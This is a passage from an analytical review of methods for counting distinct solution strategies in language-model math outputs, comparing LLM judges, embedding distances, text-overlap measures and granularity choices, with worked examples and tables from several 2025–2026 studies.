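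A solution by Claude Opus 4.6 adds the set's smallest element to every element and uses the fact that the sums lie outside the set. GPT-5.4 assigned it to the first family, while Gemini and the human reviewers assigned it to the second. But the notes for the first family cover any bound that comes from comparing the set with a shifted copy of itself, so GPT-5.4's choice also followed the instructions.

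The coders disagreed on a second solution, which divides the numbers into chains with equal steps and shows that the set can't contain two neighbours in a chain. GPT-5.4 called it novel, while Gemini put it in the second family. The reviewers also called it novel, partly because they thought it more creative than the usual argument. Creativity is not part of the definition of a strategy family, so the reviewers applied a standard that the coders had not been given.

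### Strategies outside the list

The models produced 50 valid strategies not on the lists. In one problem, a person starts at 0 and moves one step left or right on each of eight coin tosses, and the question is how likely they are to reach 4 at some point. The four listed families count the successful sequences in different ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro instead used the reflection principle, which pairs paths that reach 4 and end below it with paths that end above it. DeepSeek-V3.2 used a recursion on the position and tosses left. Both AI coders labelled both solutions "novel".

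The "novel" label shows that a solution matches no strategy on the list, but not whether two novel solutions share a strategy. The researchers counted the reflection principle and the recursion as separate strategies, which they had to decide without the list. Novel solutions therefore still need to be grouped freely, which again requires choosing how fine the groups should be.

How often a strategy counts as novel depends on how many families are listed for the problem. Thirteen of the 80 problems have only one listed family, and they account for 15 of the 50 novel strategies. That is 1.15 per problem, compared with 0.52 for the other problems. A model can look more inventive on a problem just because few people have posted solutions to it.

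### When people disagree about the criterion

Language-model judges agree well with people on questions that people also find clear. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), two researchers and an LLM judge decided whether each of 100 math attempts mainly tried to solve the problem or concluded that it was unsolvable. *Security and Privacy Taxonomy Generation from Mobile App Reviews* (2026) measured agreement on granularity, meaning whether the categories in a hierarchy were at suitable levels relative to their parent categories. The table compares the kappas from both papers with the estimates for the 80 pairs of solutions.

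| Question | Kappa between people | Kappa between judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| Does the attempt try to solve the problem? | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Do two solutions share an approach? (estimates) | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Is a category at a suitable level? | 0.35 | 0.46 |

The three tasks differ in much more than the fineness of their labels, so the table can't isolate the effect of fineness. But the last row suggests that people don't firmly agree on how fine the labels should be, which leaves a judge no shared standard to copy. The judge, GPT-4o, matched 84.8% of the 66 labels on which both annotators agreed. The published percentages imply that on the other 34 items, it matched one annotator 18 times and the other 16 times. As with the disputed pairs of solutions, a judge can agree with each annotator more often than the annotators agree with each other, without settling their disagreements.

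People and models may also describe the same group at different levels of generality. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), a person and an LLM separately named 15 clusters of reasoning steps. Eight names matched exactly, six partly and one not at all. For one cluster, the person wrote "Calculate physical properties" and the model wrote "Applying Known Formulas", which is broader. Comparing names would count this as a disagreement even though both described the same steps. Judges that rated the quality of the categories agreed only moderately with people, at 0.45 to 0.52, but reached a kappa of 0.80 on categories with clear definitions.

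Judges' agreement can stay low even after labels are merged. In *What Is a Theory Worth to an LLM Solver?*, Gao and Bi (2026) had models write short theories to help another model solve probability problems. Two LLM judges then compared 21 of these theories with the correct theorem, using five classes: the same, equivalent, partial, wrong but useful, and wrong. They agreed on 10 theories, with a kappa of 0.11. Merging the first two classes into one and the last two into another raised agreement to 11 theories and kappa to 0.18.

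Merging labels removed only one disagreement, in which one judge had called a theory "the same" as the theorem and the other had called it "equivalent". Other disagreements were between "partial" and "equivalent" or between "partial" and "wrong", which remained separate labels after the merger. With only 21 items, both kappas are imprecise, but the small rise fits the rule that merging helps only when it joins labels that judges confuse.

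Gao and Bi also checked the judges' ratings against how accurately a model solved new problems with each theory. For one group of problems, both judges' ratings closely followed this accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.95 and 0.93. For another, the correlation was 0.66 for one judge and −0.62 for the other, which tended to rate the less useful theories higher. Strategy labels are harder to check this way because every solution in a strategy count is correct, whatever its label.

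## What embeddings and text-overlap measures detect

A researcher uses the prompt to tell an LLM judge how finely to divide solutions. An embedding model gets no such instruction, so the researcher controls the granularity indirectly, by choosing a cut-off on the distance between vectors or a number of groups.

Embeddings are attractive mainly because they require less computation. A set of 64 solutions has 2,016 pairs, so asking an LLM about each pair would take 2,016 queries. An embedding model processes only the 64 solutions, and the distances between their embeddings are quick to calculate. *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions* gives this saving as the reason to use embeddings, but adds that it doesn't make the resulting distances valid.

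### Choosing a cut-off

Three solutions to the minimum problem show what a cut-off can and can't do. S1 (AM-GM) and S3 (discriminant) use different moves but share algebraic notation. S3 and S4 (tangent line) both require a real root, but S4 is about curves and lines. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an embedding model puts S1 and S3 at a distance of 0.010, S3 and S4 at 0.020, and S1 and S4 at 0.025.

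| Cut-off | Groups | Strategy count |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.010 | {S1}, {S3}, {S4} | 3 |
| Between 0.010 and 0.020 | {S1, S3}, {S4} | 2 |
| Above 0.025 | {S1, S3, S4} | 1 |

The middle row happens to match the field groups. But no cut-off gives the decisive-move groups, {S1} and {S3, S4}, because S3 always joins S1 before it joins S4. Raising the cut-off can only merge groups, so the resulting groupings are nested. The field and decisive-move levels are not nested, so clustering one set of distances this way can't produce both.

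The useful range of cut-offs can also be very narrow. Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, embedded whole solutions to 100 math problems and measured the distance between the two solutions in each of 8,986 pairs. Most distances were between 0.00 and 0.04. A cut-off of 0.05 would put nearly all the solutions to a problem in one group, and moving a cut-off by 0.01 within that range could change many groups. Another embedding model would spread the distances differently, so it may need a different cut-off.

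### Choosing the number of groups

Some algorithms, such as k-means, require the number of groups in advance. When the goal is to count strategies, that number is unknown, so researchers often try several and keep the one with the best silhouette score. This score compares each item's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the nearest other group. It is close to 1 when the groups are well separated and close to 0 when they overlap. The score requires at least two groups, so this method always finds more than one strategy, even when all the solutions share the same one.

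The range of group counts tried can determine which count scores best. *Learning How to Cube* (2026) clustered 2,000 reasoning traces on a logic task by their word frequencies, trying 3 to 10 groups. The best silhouette score was only 0.088, at 10 groups, the largest number allowed. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026) tried 5 to 12 groups on solutions by eight models. On competition problems from the MATH collection, the best number was 5 for every model, the smallest allowed. Neither result is good evidence of how many kinds of solution there were.

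HDBSCAN, another common algorithm, finds dense regions and needs no preset number of groups. *Systematic Diagnosis of Brittle Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) used it to group sentences from solutions, then had an LLM name the groups. But HDBSCAN needs a minimum group size, and it treats items outside any dense region as noise. If the minimum is three, a strategy that appears in only one or two rollouts can't form its own group.

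### Five measures of variety

Many studies skip the grouping and score variety directly. Lee and colleagues tested five such measures. In each, a higher score means more variety.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| N-gram distance | One minus the share of short word sequences that two solutions have in common |
| Self-BLEU (reversed) | One minus the average overlap in word sequences between each solution and all the others, as scored by BLEU, a measure from machine translation |
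| Cosine distance | One minus the cosine of the angle between the embeddings of two whole solutions |
| Distinct equations | The number of different equations in a set of solutions, divided by the total number of equations |
| Reasoning Path Divergence (RPD) | The average distance from each step of the shorter solution to the closest step of the longer one, using embeddings of LLM-written step summaries |

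For n-gram distance, Lee and colleagues mainly used bigrams (two-word sequences), which matched differences in strategy better than sequences of three or four words. But bigram distance can be smaller between two different steps than between two wordings of the same step. "Set the derivative to zero" and "Put the derivative equal to zero" describe the same step and share two of seven distinct bigrams, so their distance is 5/7, or 0.71. "Set the discriminant to zero" describes a different step, but it shares two of six distinct bigrams with the first sentence, for a distance of 4/6, or 0.67.

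Lee and colleagues found the same reversal in real solutions. Two solutions used a discriminant but handled the algebra differently, while a third used another method in notation similar to the second's. Bigram and cosine distance were both larger between the two discriminant solutions than between the second and third.

### Shared text and rewording

Lee and colleagues identify two causes. The first is scaffolding, the text that most correct solutions to a problem share regardless of strategy, such as restated conditions, routine set-up and answer format. To measure it, they calculated the percentage of a problem's correct solutions that contain each word. They averaged these percentages over all the words in each solution, then over the solutions. The median across the 20 problems in their human-labelled set was 61.2%.

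They then split the problems at the median overlap. Bigram and cosine distance were much worse at separating same-strategy from different-strategy pairs in the high-overlap half. This fits the explanation that shared text outweighs the part of a solution that shows its strategy. But each half contains only ten problems, and the halves may differ in other ways, such as branch of mathematics. The 61.2% figure includes ordinary words and symbols such as "the" and "=", so it overstates how much of a solution is shared set-up.

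The second cause is rewording. An LLM can rewrite a solution without changing its strategy, for example by turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0. Lee and colleagues made three light rewrites of each solution, which changed local wording or notation, and three heavier ones, which also changed the overall presentation. Even the light rewrites put same-strategy pairs further apart than the original different-strategy pairs, and the heavier rewrites added little further distance.

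This comparison is somewhat biased against the measures, because only the same-strategy pairs contained rewritten solutions. Rewriting solutions in the different-strategy pairs would probably have moved those further apart too. Still, the test shows that a change of wording can affect these measures more than a change of strategy. This matters when comparing two models, or one model before and after training, because their writing styles may differ as well as their strategies.

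### One strategy against two, and three against four

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the measures can rank whole sets of solutions. They sampled 32 solutions per problem from each of three models, kept the correct ones, and had their LLM judge group them by strategy. For each problem, they then drew 500 pairs of four-solution sets, in which one set had one more strategy than the other, and recorded how often each measure gave the more varied set the higher score.

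All five measures did well at telling one strategy from two, but much worse at telling two from three or three from four. The same pattern appeared with sets of six and on harder, olympiad-level problems from OlympiadBench. Lee and colleagues conclude that the measures detect coarse differences in variety but do poorly on finer ones.

Part of the drop, however, follows from the design. Four solutions make six pairs, and the number of those pairs that differ in strategy changes much less in the harder comparisons:

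| Strategies compared | Solutions per strategy in each set | Pairs with different strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4; 2 + 2 | 0 and 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 + 2; 2 + 1 + 1 | 4 and 5 |
| 3 and 4 | 2 + 1 + 1; 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 5 and 6 |

For a measure that averages distances over pairs, the expected difference between the two sets is therefore four times as large in the first comparison as in the others. Suppose such a measure correctly ranks a set with one strategy against a set with two 85% of the time. If the random variation is normally distributed and equally large in every comparison, the measure would be right only about 60% of the time in the other two comparisons, even though it separates any single pair of solutions equally well in all three.

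The comparisons also use different problems, because few problems have four strategies. For one model, Qwen3-8B, 178 problems could be used to compare one strategy with two, but only 58 could be used to compare three with four. The judge defines the reference groups, so if it wrongly splits one strategy into two, a measure that correctly shows no difference is counted as wrong. Such splits are most likely in problems with many groups.

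These comparisons vary the number of strategies but not the fineness of the labels. Comparing three strategies with four is a harder task, but all the groups come from the same prompt. To find the level that a measure reflects, researchers would need to group the same solutions three times, once by field, once by decisive move and once by execution, and then check which grouping best matches the measure's distances.

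A test on single pairs avoids the problem of averaging. It measures how often a different-strategy pair has a greater distance than a same-strategy pair. Cosine distance did worst for all three models, and bigram distance did best for two of them. RPD, which needs an LLM to summarise every solution, was no better than bigram distance. Lee and colleagues also replaced their embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, with four others, two for general text and two for computer code. Cosine distance still performed worse when both sets contained several strategies, so the weakness is not limited to one embedding model.

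### Comparing steps instead of whole solutions

Ju and colleagues designed RPD to reduce the influence of calculation and writing style. An LLM, Qwen3-14B, first summarises each solution in three to five steps. An embedding model turns each step into a vector, and a program finds the closest step in the longer list for every step in the shorter one. If the shorter list has m steps and their smallest distances are d₁ to dₘ, the score is

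RPD = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₘ) / m

The summary prompt largely determines the granularity, as it does for judges that group summaries. It describes "Use a formula to get the result" as too vague and "Calculate 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2" as too concrete, and recommends "Combine the individual rates to find the total work rate".

The formula gives every step equal weight, although one step may be decisive. If two four-step solutions match on three steps and are 0.4 apart on the decisive one, their RPD is only 0.1. The formula also leaves out any step in the longer list that is not the closest match for a step in the shorter one. This helps with S5 and S8, where the extra substitution hardly matters, but it would also leave out a decisive extra step.

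To test RPD, Ju and colleagues had several methods pick the most different pair of solutions to each of 100 problems. An LLM judge then decided whether the two solutions used different strategies. On a separate set of 100 pairs that people had labelled, half with the same strategy and half with different ones, the judge recognised 82% of the different pairs but also called 26% of the same-strategy pairs different. The last column below shows an estimate, based on these error rates, of how many of the chosen pairs really differed.

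| Method of choosing the pair | Judge says different | Estimate after correcting for judge errors |
|---|---|---|
| RPD | 53% | 48% |
| Embedding of the whole summary | 48% | 39% |
| LLM chooses from the summaries | 44% | 32% |
| Embedding of the full solution | 40% | 25% |
| Random choice | 27% | 2% |

The corrected figures have margins of error of at least 15 percentage points, and the judge's error rates may have differed on these pairs. Still, the correction suggests that most of the apparent successes of random choice were false alarms. This is plausible because an earlier LLM check found only one strategy among all the solutions to 58% of the candidate problems. The evidence that summaries improve on full-text embeddings is fairly good, but RPD's lead over an embedding of the whole summary rests on five problems.

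The judge's instructions were also unclear about granularity. The judge was to assume that the two solutions shared a high-level strategy and look for differences within it, but to answer "different" only if the high-level strategies were completely distinct.

One of Ju and colleagues' examples shows how a high RPD can reflect vocabulary. The problem asks for the largest a for which ax = x³ + 1 has a real solution. One solution writes a as a function of x and sets its derivative to zero. The other finds the point where the line y = ax touches the curve y = x³ + 1. The RPD is 0.274, higher than for about 90% of pairs, and Ju and colleagues treat the strategies as fundamentally different. But both solutions amount to finding a double root, one with calculus and the other with a tangent line, so a coder who classifies solutions by their decisive move could group them together. The problem is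 also faulty, since every cubic equation has a real root and so there is no largest a.

### Comparing clusters with human labels

No study appears to have clustered math solutions by embedding and compared the clusters with groups that people made by strategy. The physics study used similar material, 992 handwritten exam solutions. Solutions that were close together tended to have somewhat more similar marks, but the clusters still mixed different marks. Such clusters could still be good strategy groups, since two students can use the same method and only one of them carry it out correctly. An additional experiment with artificial solutions is more relevant, because it suggested that embeddings, like novices, group physics solutions by surface features instead of concepts.

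*Anna Karenina Strikes Again* (2024) clustered student answers to two questions and compared the clusters with human-defined profiles of what the students understood, not of the strategies they used. Even with the correct number of profiles, six for one question and seven for the other, k-means reached an adjusted Rand index of only 0.122 and 0.191, not far above chance. HDBSCAN reached only 0.037 and 0.038, even with its best settings. Setting the correct number of clusters does not help much if the embedding groups answers by something other than the profiles.

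### Looking past the wording

Ye, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Does My Embedding Reflect That A = B?*, collected 270 pairs of equivalent mathematical statements written in the vocabularies of different fields, such as set theory and category theory. For each statement, they checked whether its partner was the closest of the other 539. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the model that Lee and colleagues and Ju and colleagues used, the partner was closest 17.0% of the time, compared with about 0.2% for random guessing. The embeddings therefore carry some information about equivalence, but the statements still clustered mainly by field. *MathNet* (2026) reports that models searching for equivalent problems similarly rely on shared keywords such as "triangle".

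Ye and colleagues then trained the embedding model to place formal and informal versions of a theorem close together, which raised the success rate to 27.2%. Such training might bring S3 and S4 closer. But equivalence of statements is too broad a criterion for strategies. All eight solutions to the minimum problem prove the same statement, so grouping them only by what they prove would put them all in one group.

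Pradhan, Prihar and Ottmar (2026), in *Towards Generalizable Representations of Mathematical Solution Strategies*, embedded each line of students' algebra and subtracted each vector from the next to represent the change between lines. The line vectors clustered by problem, while the differences clustered by operation, such as addition or factorisation. Ideally, the step from x + 1 + 1 to x + 2 would resemble the step from y + 5 + 5 to y + 10. This method describes solutions at roughly the execution level, and Pradhan and colleagues had no human strategy labels to test it against.

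Solutions can also be compared by the model's internal activity instead of their text. Goudarzi and colleagues had each model reread its own solutions and recorded how active and influential each part of the network was. They clustered the solutions by these records and, separately, by their words. A single mathematical topic accounted for more than 70% of the solutions in 81.8% of the word clusters, but in only 36.9% of the activity clusters. Two LLM judges found a specific shared approach in 77% and 82% of the activity clusters, compared with 11% and 6% of mixed control groups. People did not check these judgments.

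Those clusters contain solutions to many problems, whereas a strategy count compares solutions to one problem. Goudarzi and colleagues came closer to that comparison in a further test, where they asked each model to solve 50 problems by different approaches and also reworded each problem twice. The requested approaches fell into at least two clusters for 60% to 96% of the problems, depending on the model. In seven of the eight models, 70% to 84% of the rewordings stayed in the original cluster.

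The two rates are not directly comparable because one counts problems and the other counts rewordings. For the smallest Qwen2.5 model, different approaches changed the cluster on 64% of problems, and 28 of the 100 rewordings changed it. Those 28 could affect anywhere from 28% to 56% of the problems, so the gap between the two may be smaller than it appears.

A more direct way to set the granularity is to train on labelled examples. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trained Qwen3-Embedding-4B on annotated math solutions to classify whether two solutions are equivalent. The annotations, rather than an arbitrary cosine distance, then determine the boundary between "same" and "different". Such a classifier would learn to separate S3 from S4 if trained on field-level labels, and to group them if trained on decisive-move labels.

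## Which level makes a strategy count meaningful for evaluation

A strategy count is a sound basis for comparing models if it passes four tests:

- Different annotators get about the same count from the same solutions.
- The count varies. It is not one on nearly every problem, and it is not simply the number of solutions.
- The groups match differences that mathematicians care about.
- The count predicts something useful, such as how much a model gains from repeated attempts.

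The decisive-move level does best overall, although nobody has run the first and last tests on all three levels. The table shows the results of applying them to the levels used for the eight solutions to the minimum problem.

| | Field | Decisive move | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count for the eight solutions | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Annotators reproduce it | No separate figures | Highest published agreement, on an easy test | Lowest published agreement, on unclear speech |
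| It varies | Often stuck at one | Yes, on most problems | Close to the number of solutions |
| It matches differences that matter | Some | Most, if coders agree on which equivalences to ignore | Few |
| It predicts something useful | Untested | Some evidence | Untested |

The solutions to the minimum problem come from three branches of mathematics, which makes the field level look more useful than it is for the many competition problems whose solutions come from only one. *Beyond Accuracy* lists four strategy families for the coin-toss problem, and models added two more strategies, the reflection principle and a recursion. All six count sequences of tosses, so the field count is one.

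The execution level has the opposite fault. If nearly every solution forms its own group, a model with eight correct solutions scores about eight, so the count measures accuracy, which can be measured without strategy labels.

Decisive-move counts vary between problems. *Beyond Accuracy* lists between one and six human families per problem, and more than one for 67 of the 80 problems. Part of this spread comes from the problem selection, which deliberately mixed problems with many posted solutions and problems with only one. This level can also fail the third test, as when the list for m⁴ + 1 separates direct expansion from Hensel's lemma.

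Whether a strategy count is meaningful depends on the problems as well as the labels. Lee and colleagues searched three collections for problems with at least three distinct approaches that a small model could carry out. Such problems made up 0.7% of GSM8K, a set of easy word problems, 32.9% of MATH and 48.6% of OlympiadBench. The search also discarded problems with very short solutions, which may explain part of the low figure for GSM8K. Still, the strategy count on easy word problems would probably be close to one for every model unless the labels were very fine.

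### How labelling errors inflate a count

Suppose 16 correct solutions all share one strategy, and a judge wrongly splits off each of them with probability 5%. If every split-off solution becomes its own group, the expected count is 1 + 16 × 0.05, or 1.8. If the judge puts them all in one extra group, the expected count is still 1.56.

The next table uses the first assumption and varies the number of true strategies among the 16 solutions.

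| True groups | True count | Expected count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 group of 16 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 2 groups of 8 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 4 groups of 4 | 4 | 4.8 |
| 8 groups of 2 | 8 | 8.8 |
| 16 single solutions | 16 | 16 |

The error adds nearly the same amount to most of these counts, so it distorts low counts proportionally more. A model that uses two strategies has twice the true count of a model that uses one, but its expected count is only about 1.6 times as high.

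Random merging errors distort the strategy count less than consistent ones. A strategy disappears from the count only if the judge moves all of its solutions to other groups, which takes four errors for a strategy with four solutions but only one for a strategy with a single solution. A judge that always treats S3 and S4 as the same loses a strategy whenever both occur.

A splitting rate of 5% would separate about 10% of same-strategy pairs. In tests by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5.2 differed from the reference labels on 15% of all pairs and 3% of the clear ones. They do not report how many of these errors were wrong splits, and their prompt favours merging, so the true splitting rate could be well below 5%.

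An inflation of 0.8 is larger than most differences between models. Under standard training, the 3-billion-parameter model in Lee and colleagues' study lost about 0.52 strategies in the main run, 0.60 on average over three random seeds, and 0.85 when training lasted twice as long. Most of the inflation cancels out when two models are compared if the judge splits their solutions at the same rate. But each percentage point of difference between the rates adds 0.16 to one model's count, so a difference of just over three points could produce the whole drop in the main run, and just over five points could produce the drop after longer training.

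The judge's error rates might well differ between models, since training changes how a model writes. The 80 pairs used to test the judge came from three untrained models, none of which Lee and colleagues included in their comparison of strategy counts. A better check would measure the judge's errors separately on solutions from each model in that comparison.

Ignoring groups with only one solution would remove most false strategies, but it would also remove real ones. If 12 of 16 solutions share a strategy and the other four each use a different one, the count would fall from five to one. A safer approach would be for a person to read only the solutions that the judge left in groups of their own.

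### Comparing equal numbers of solutions

Counts also rise with the number of solutions examined, even if the model's habits stay the same. Lee and colleagues correct for this by grouping up to 64 correct solutions and calculating how many strategies a random 16 of them would contain on average. With M solutions in groups of size nᵢ, the expected count in a sample of N is

sum over groups of [1 − C(M − nᵢ, N) / C(M, N)]

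C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N solutions from M, and the fraction is the chance that the sample includes none of a group's solutions. With M = 64 and N = 16, a strategy used once adds 0.25 to the count, and one used four times adds 0.69.

The correction doesn't remove labelling errors. With a 5% splitting rate, 64 solutions that share one strategy would produce about 3.2 false groups. Each adds 0.25 to the expected count, bringing it back to 1.8. Fixing the number of correct solutions also limits the choice of problems. Lee and colleagues could use only those on which every version of their smaller model had at least 16 correct solutions.

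### Strategies that models list on request

*Beyond Accuracy* instead measures how many strategies a model can list when asked. The researchers asked four leading models of spring 2026 to solve each problem with several distinct strategies. The prompt defined a strategy by its critical reasoning and did not count differences in algebraic manipulation, so the models and the coders were aiming for the same level. Each model answered once per problem.

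| | Valid strategies | Human families found (of 217) | Problems solved (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 184 | 150 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 152 | 128 | 77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 151 | 130 | 78 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 110 | 100 | 69 |

Each model listed fewer strategies than the 217 families in the human list, but that list pools solutions by many people, while each model's count comes from a single response per problem. Together, the four models found 175 of the human families and 50 other valid strategies, for a total of 225, slightly more than the human list. They still found fewer in geometry (45 versus 53) and number theory (41 versus 45).

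Accuracy also affects these counts, because a model gets no credit for invalid solutions. Claude solved 76 problems when asked for one solution but only 69 when asked for several. It listed 1.59 strategies per problem solved, and GPT-5.4 listed 1.94. This gap is about a third smaller than the gap per problem attempted, so part of Claude's low count comes from failed solutions rather than a lack of variety.

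### Whether the ranking would survive relabelling

Nobody has relabelled these solutions at another level, but the strategy counts at the two extremes can be calculated. If labels were so coarse that all solutions to a problem shared a strategy, each model's count would be the number of problems it solved, which is about 80 for Gemini, 78 for GPT-5.4, 77 for DeepSeek and 69 for Claude. If labels were so fine that no two solutions shared a strategy, each model's count would be its number of valid solutions.

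Between these extremes, merging two families lowers a model's count only if the model used both, so coarser labels tend to reduce the highest counts most. For Gemini to tie with DeepSeek, it would have to lose 32 more strategies than DeepSeek under the new labels. Gemini's first place and Claude's last place look fairly safe, but the order of DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 does not, because DeepSeek leads by one strategy in the total and trails by two in human families.

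Some of the labels could have been different. The two AI coders disagreed on a solution's strategy, validity or correctness in 184 of 924 cases, which people then settled. The researchers also revised a few families after seeing what the models wrote. If a revision splits a family in two, every model that used both versions gains a strategy and no model loses one. Publishing the counts from before and after would show whether the revisions favoured any model.

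Chance variation between runs may matter more than the labels. The researchers ran the same prompt twice more on 20 of the problems, which together have 55 human families. The table gives each model's totals after one run and after all three.

| | All strategies, one run | All strategies, three runs | Human families, one run | Human families, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46 | 54 | 35 | 39 |
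| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 35 | 46 | 28 | 38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 | 44 | 28 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28 | 33 | 25 | 30 |

Gemini had found seven more human families than DeepSeek after one run, but only one more after three. One extra run added eight strategies to DeepSeek's total, or 0.4 per problem, which equals the average gap between the two models on the full set of 80 problems. A count from one response can therefore underestimate how many strategies a model can produce if it lists only a few at a time.

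*Beyond Accuracy* also gives combined totals of 144, 167 and 177 distinct strategies after one, two and three runs. Each total is the sum of the four models' separate counts, so a strategy that all four found counts four times. The gains shrink with each run, but the totals overstate how many different strategies the models found together.

Rankings are more fragile when the gaps are small, as with Lee and colleagues' trained models, whose order changed with the judge.

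### Coverage of human methods

Scoring a model by the share of a fixed list of strategies it finds avoids rewarding it for splitting one idea into several. Hu and colleagues used this measure in a hand evaluation of 20 problems from the AIME, an American competition. Each problem's list came from several human write-ups, typically three to five, after merging those with the same core plan. A Qwen2.5 model attempted each problem 32 times, both before and after their training.

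The trained model covered more methods on four problems and the same number on the other 16. If training made no difference, all four differences would favour the trained model about 6% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but weak. Hu and colleagues also fix the number of attempts rather than the number of correct solutions. A more accurate model produces more correct solutions from the same number of attempts, and may cover more of the listed methods for that reason alone.

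One of the four gains depends on how finely the list divides methods. The problem concerns a 2 × 2 grid of unit squares, whose 12 unit segments must each be red or blue so that every square has two red sides and two blue. How many colourings are there? Each square has two sides inside the grid and two on its edge. Once the four inner segments have colours, a square with one red inner side has two possible colourings for its outer sides, and any other square has one. Adding the cases with zero to four red inner segments gives

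1 + 16 + 48 + 16 + 1 = 82

The list has four methods: a formulation with 0s and 1s, casework on the inner segments, a "trail/flow" viewpoint and dynamic programming. The first three add up these same five cases. They differ in whether the solver describes a red side as a variable equal to 1, a coloured segment or part of a path.

The untrained model found only the first of the four methods, so its coverage was 25%. After training, it found the first three, which raised its coverage to 75%. If a coder merged those three methods into one, the list would have only two methods and the model would cover half of it both before and after training, so the gain would disappear.

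A gain on a geometry problem depends less on fine labels. Two tangents to a triangle's circumcircle meet at D, the line from A to D crosses the circle again at P, and the solver has to find AP. Coverage rose from two of five methods to all five after training. Two of the five find AD in different ways and then finish with the same theorem, and two others use the special properties of the line AD. Merging each of these pairs would leave three methods, of which the untrained model covers two and the trained model all three, so the gain would shrink from 60 percentage points to 33.

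### Whether more strategies help

The best evidence that strategy counts matter comes from a controlled experiment by Lee and colleagues. For each problem, they took several distinct plans that were known to work and had a model write solutions following each one. They compared sets of equal size that covered one, two or four plans. A set of 16 solutions, for example, had all 16 from one plan, eight from each of two plans, or four from each of four plans. The expected average accuracy per solution was the same for every set, so any difference between the sets came from the mix of plans.

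Three ways of using the solutions were tested: taking the most common answer, letting a separate model pick the best solution, and checking whether at least one was correct. The table shows the accuracy of the most common answer among 16 solutions.

| Model | One plan | Two plans | Four plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.1% | 62.9% | 64.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.0% | 51.4% | 57.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.2% | 69.6% | 71.6% |

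Going from one plan to four also raised accuracy by 5.7 to 8.4 percentage points when a separate model chose the solution, and by 4.5 to 7.7 points when any correct solution counted. For all three models, the most common answer among eight solutions from four plans was more accurate than the most common among 16 from one plan.

Suppose one plan always leads a model to the right answer and another never does. If a researcher picks one plan at random for all 16 attempts, the answers are either all right or all wrong. Splitting the attempts evenly between the two plans gives the same average accuracy of 50% but guarantees a correct solution. A second plan helps when it fails on different problems from the first, so two plans that always fail together would raise the strategy count without adding any benefit.

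The gains were smaller when GPT-4o-mini wrote its own plans. With 16 solutions, moving from one plan to four raised the accuracy of the most common answer by 2.4 points, compared with 6.4 points for plans it didn't write. When a separate model picked among 16 solutions, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

This experiment supports roughly the decisive-move level, because the prompt for writing plans defined two plans as the same if they shared a core mechanism. But it doesn't show that this level predicts gains better than the others. That would require comparing sets that differ only in field or only in execution. Lee and colleagues also counted the plans they supplied rather than the strategies a judge found in the finished solutions.

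### Strategies that a model can carry out

In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-4B to write three solutions in one response. The first copy learned from examples that used three approaches, and the second learned from examples that presented one approach in three formats. The two were about equally accurate when asked for a single solution. When they wrote three solutions to each OlympiadBench problem, 67.6% of the first copy's solutions were correct, compared with 55.5% of the second's.

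The share of problems with at least one correct solution rose less, from 65.8% to 69.8%, and on AIME problems it fell from 58.3% to 56.7%. Learning to seek several approaches therefore improved the average solution more clearly than it increased the number of problems solved.

Most of the benefit came on problems where Qwen3-4B could carry out the alternative approaches. On these, the copy trained on several approaches had an average accuracy 11.7 points higher. Lee and colleagues also found 30 problems with alternatives that a stronger model could carry out but Qwen3-4B could not, and on those the gain was 3.5 points (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 7.5). These problems may differ in other ways, such as difficulty, but the result suggests that counting the strategies a model can complete is more useful than counting all the strategies a problem allows. Counts based only on correct solutions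 already exclude strategies the model can't complete.

### Points for the degree of difference

Mathematics educators have a score that doesn't require choosing one level. Leikin and Lev (2012), in *Mathematical creativity in generally gifted and mathematically excelling adolescents*, use a scheme that Leikin introduced in 2009 for students who solve one problem in several ways. The first correct solution earns 10 points for flexibility. Each later solution earns

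- 10 points if it belongs to a different group of strategies;
- 1 point if it belongs to a group already used but has a clear, minor difference;
- 0.1 points if it is almost identical to an earlier solution.

The total combines three counts, so a score of 21.3 means two groups, one minor variation and three near copies. Grouped by decisive move, the eight solutions to the minimum problem would score 43.1, with four groups, three minor variations (S2, S4 and S7) and one near copy (S8, which repeats S5 on a different scale).

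A scorer still has to decide whether each solution earns 10, 1 or 0.1 points. Leikin and Lev separate groups by representation, by the properties used (such as theorems or auxiliary constructions) or by branch of mathematics. Under that definition, S4 could earn 10 points for its use of a graph, which would raise the total to 52.1. The weights, which make ten minor variations worth as much as one new strategy, are also a choice rather than a finding.

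The score's digits can be read as separate counts only for small sets. If a model wrote 64 nearly identical solutions, it would score 10 + 63 × 0.1, or 16.3, which looks like one group, six variations and three copies. For large sets of rollouts, reporting the three counts separately would be clearer.

Granularity also affects the scheme's separate score for originality, which depends partly on the share of the group that used a strategy. A strategy used by fewer than 15% of students earns 10 points, and one used by 15% to 40% earns 1. If 10% of students used a discriminant and another 10% used a tangent line, each strategy would earn 10 points, but if a coder merged them, the combined strategy would reach 20% and earn only 1. *Evaluating the potential of tasks to occasion mathematical creativity* uses fifth-grade students' work on three tasks to raise further questions about such measures.

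### Counts weighted by similarity

Ecologists face a similar problem when they count species, since ten kinds of beetle are less varied than ten unrelated animals. The mathematicians Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold developed a family of measures that takes the similarity between species into account. Applied to solutions, one of these measures is

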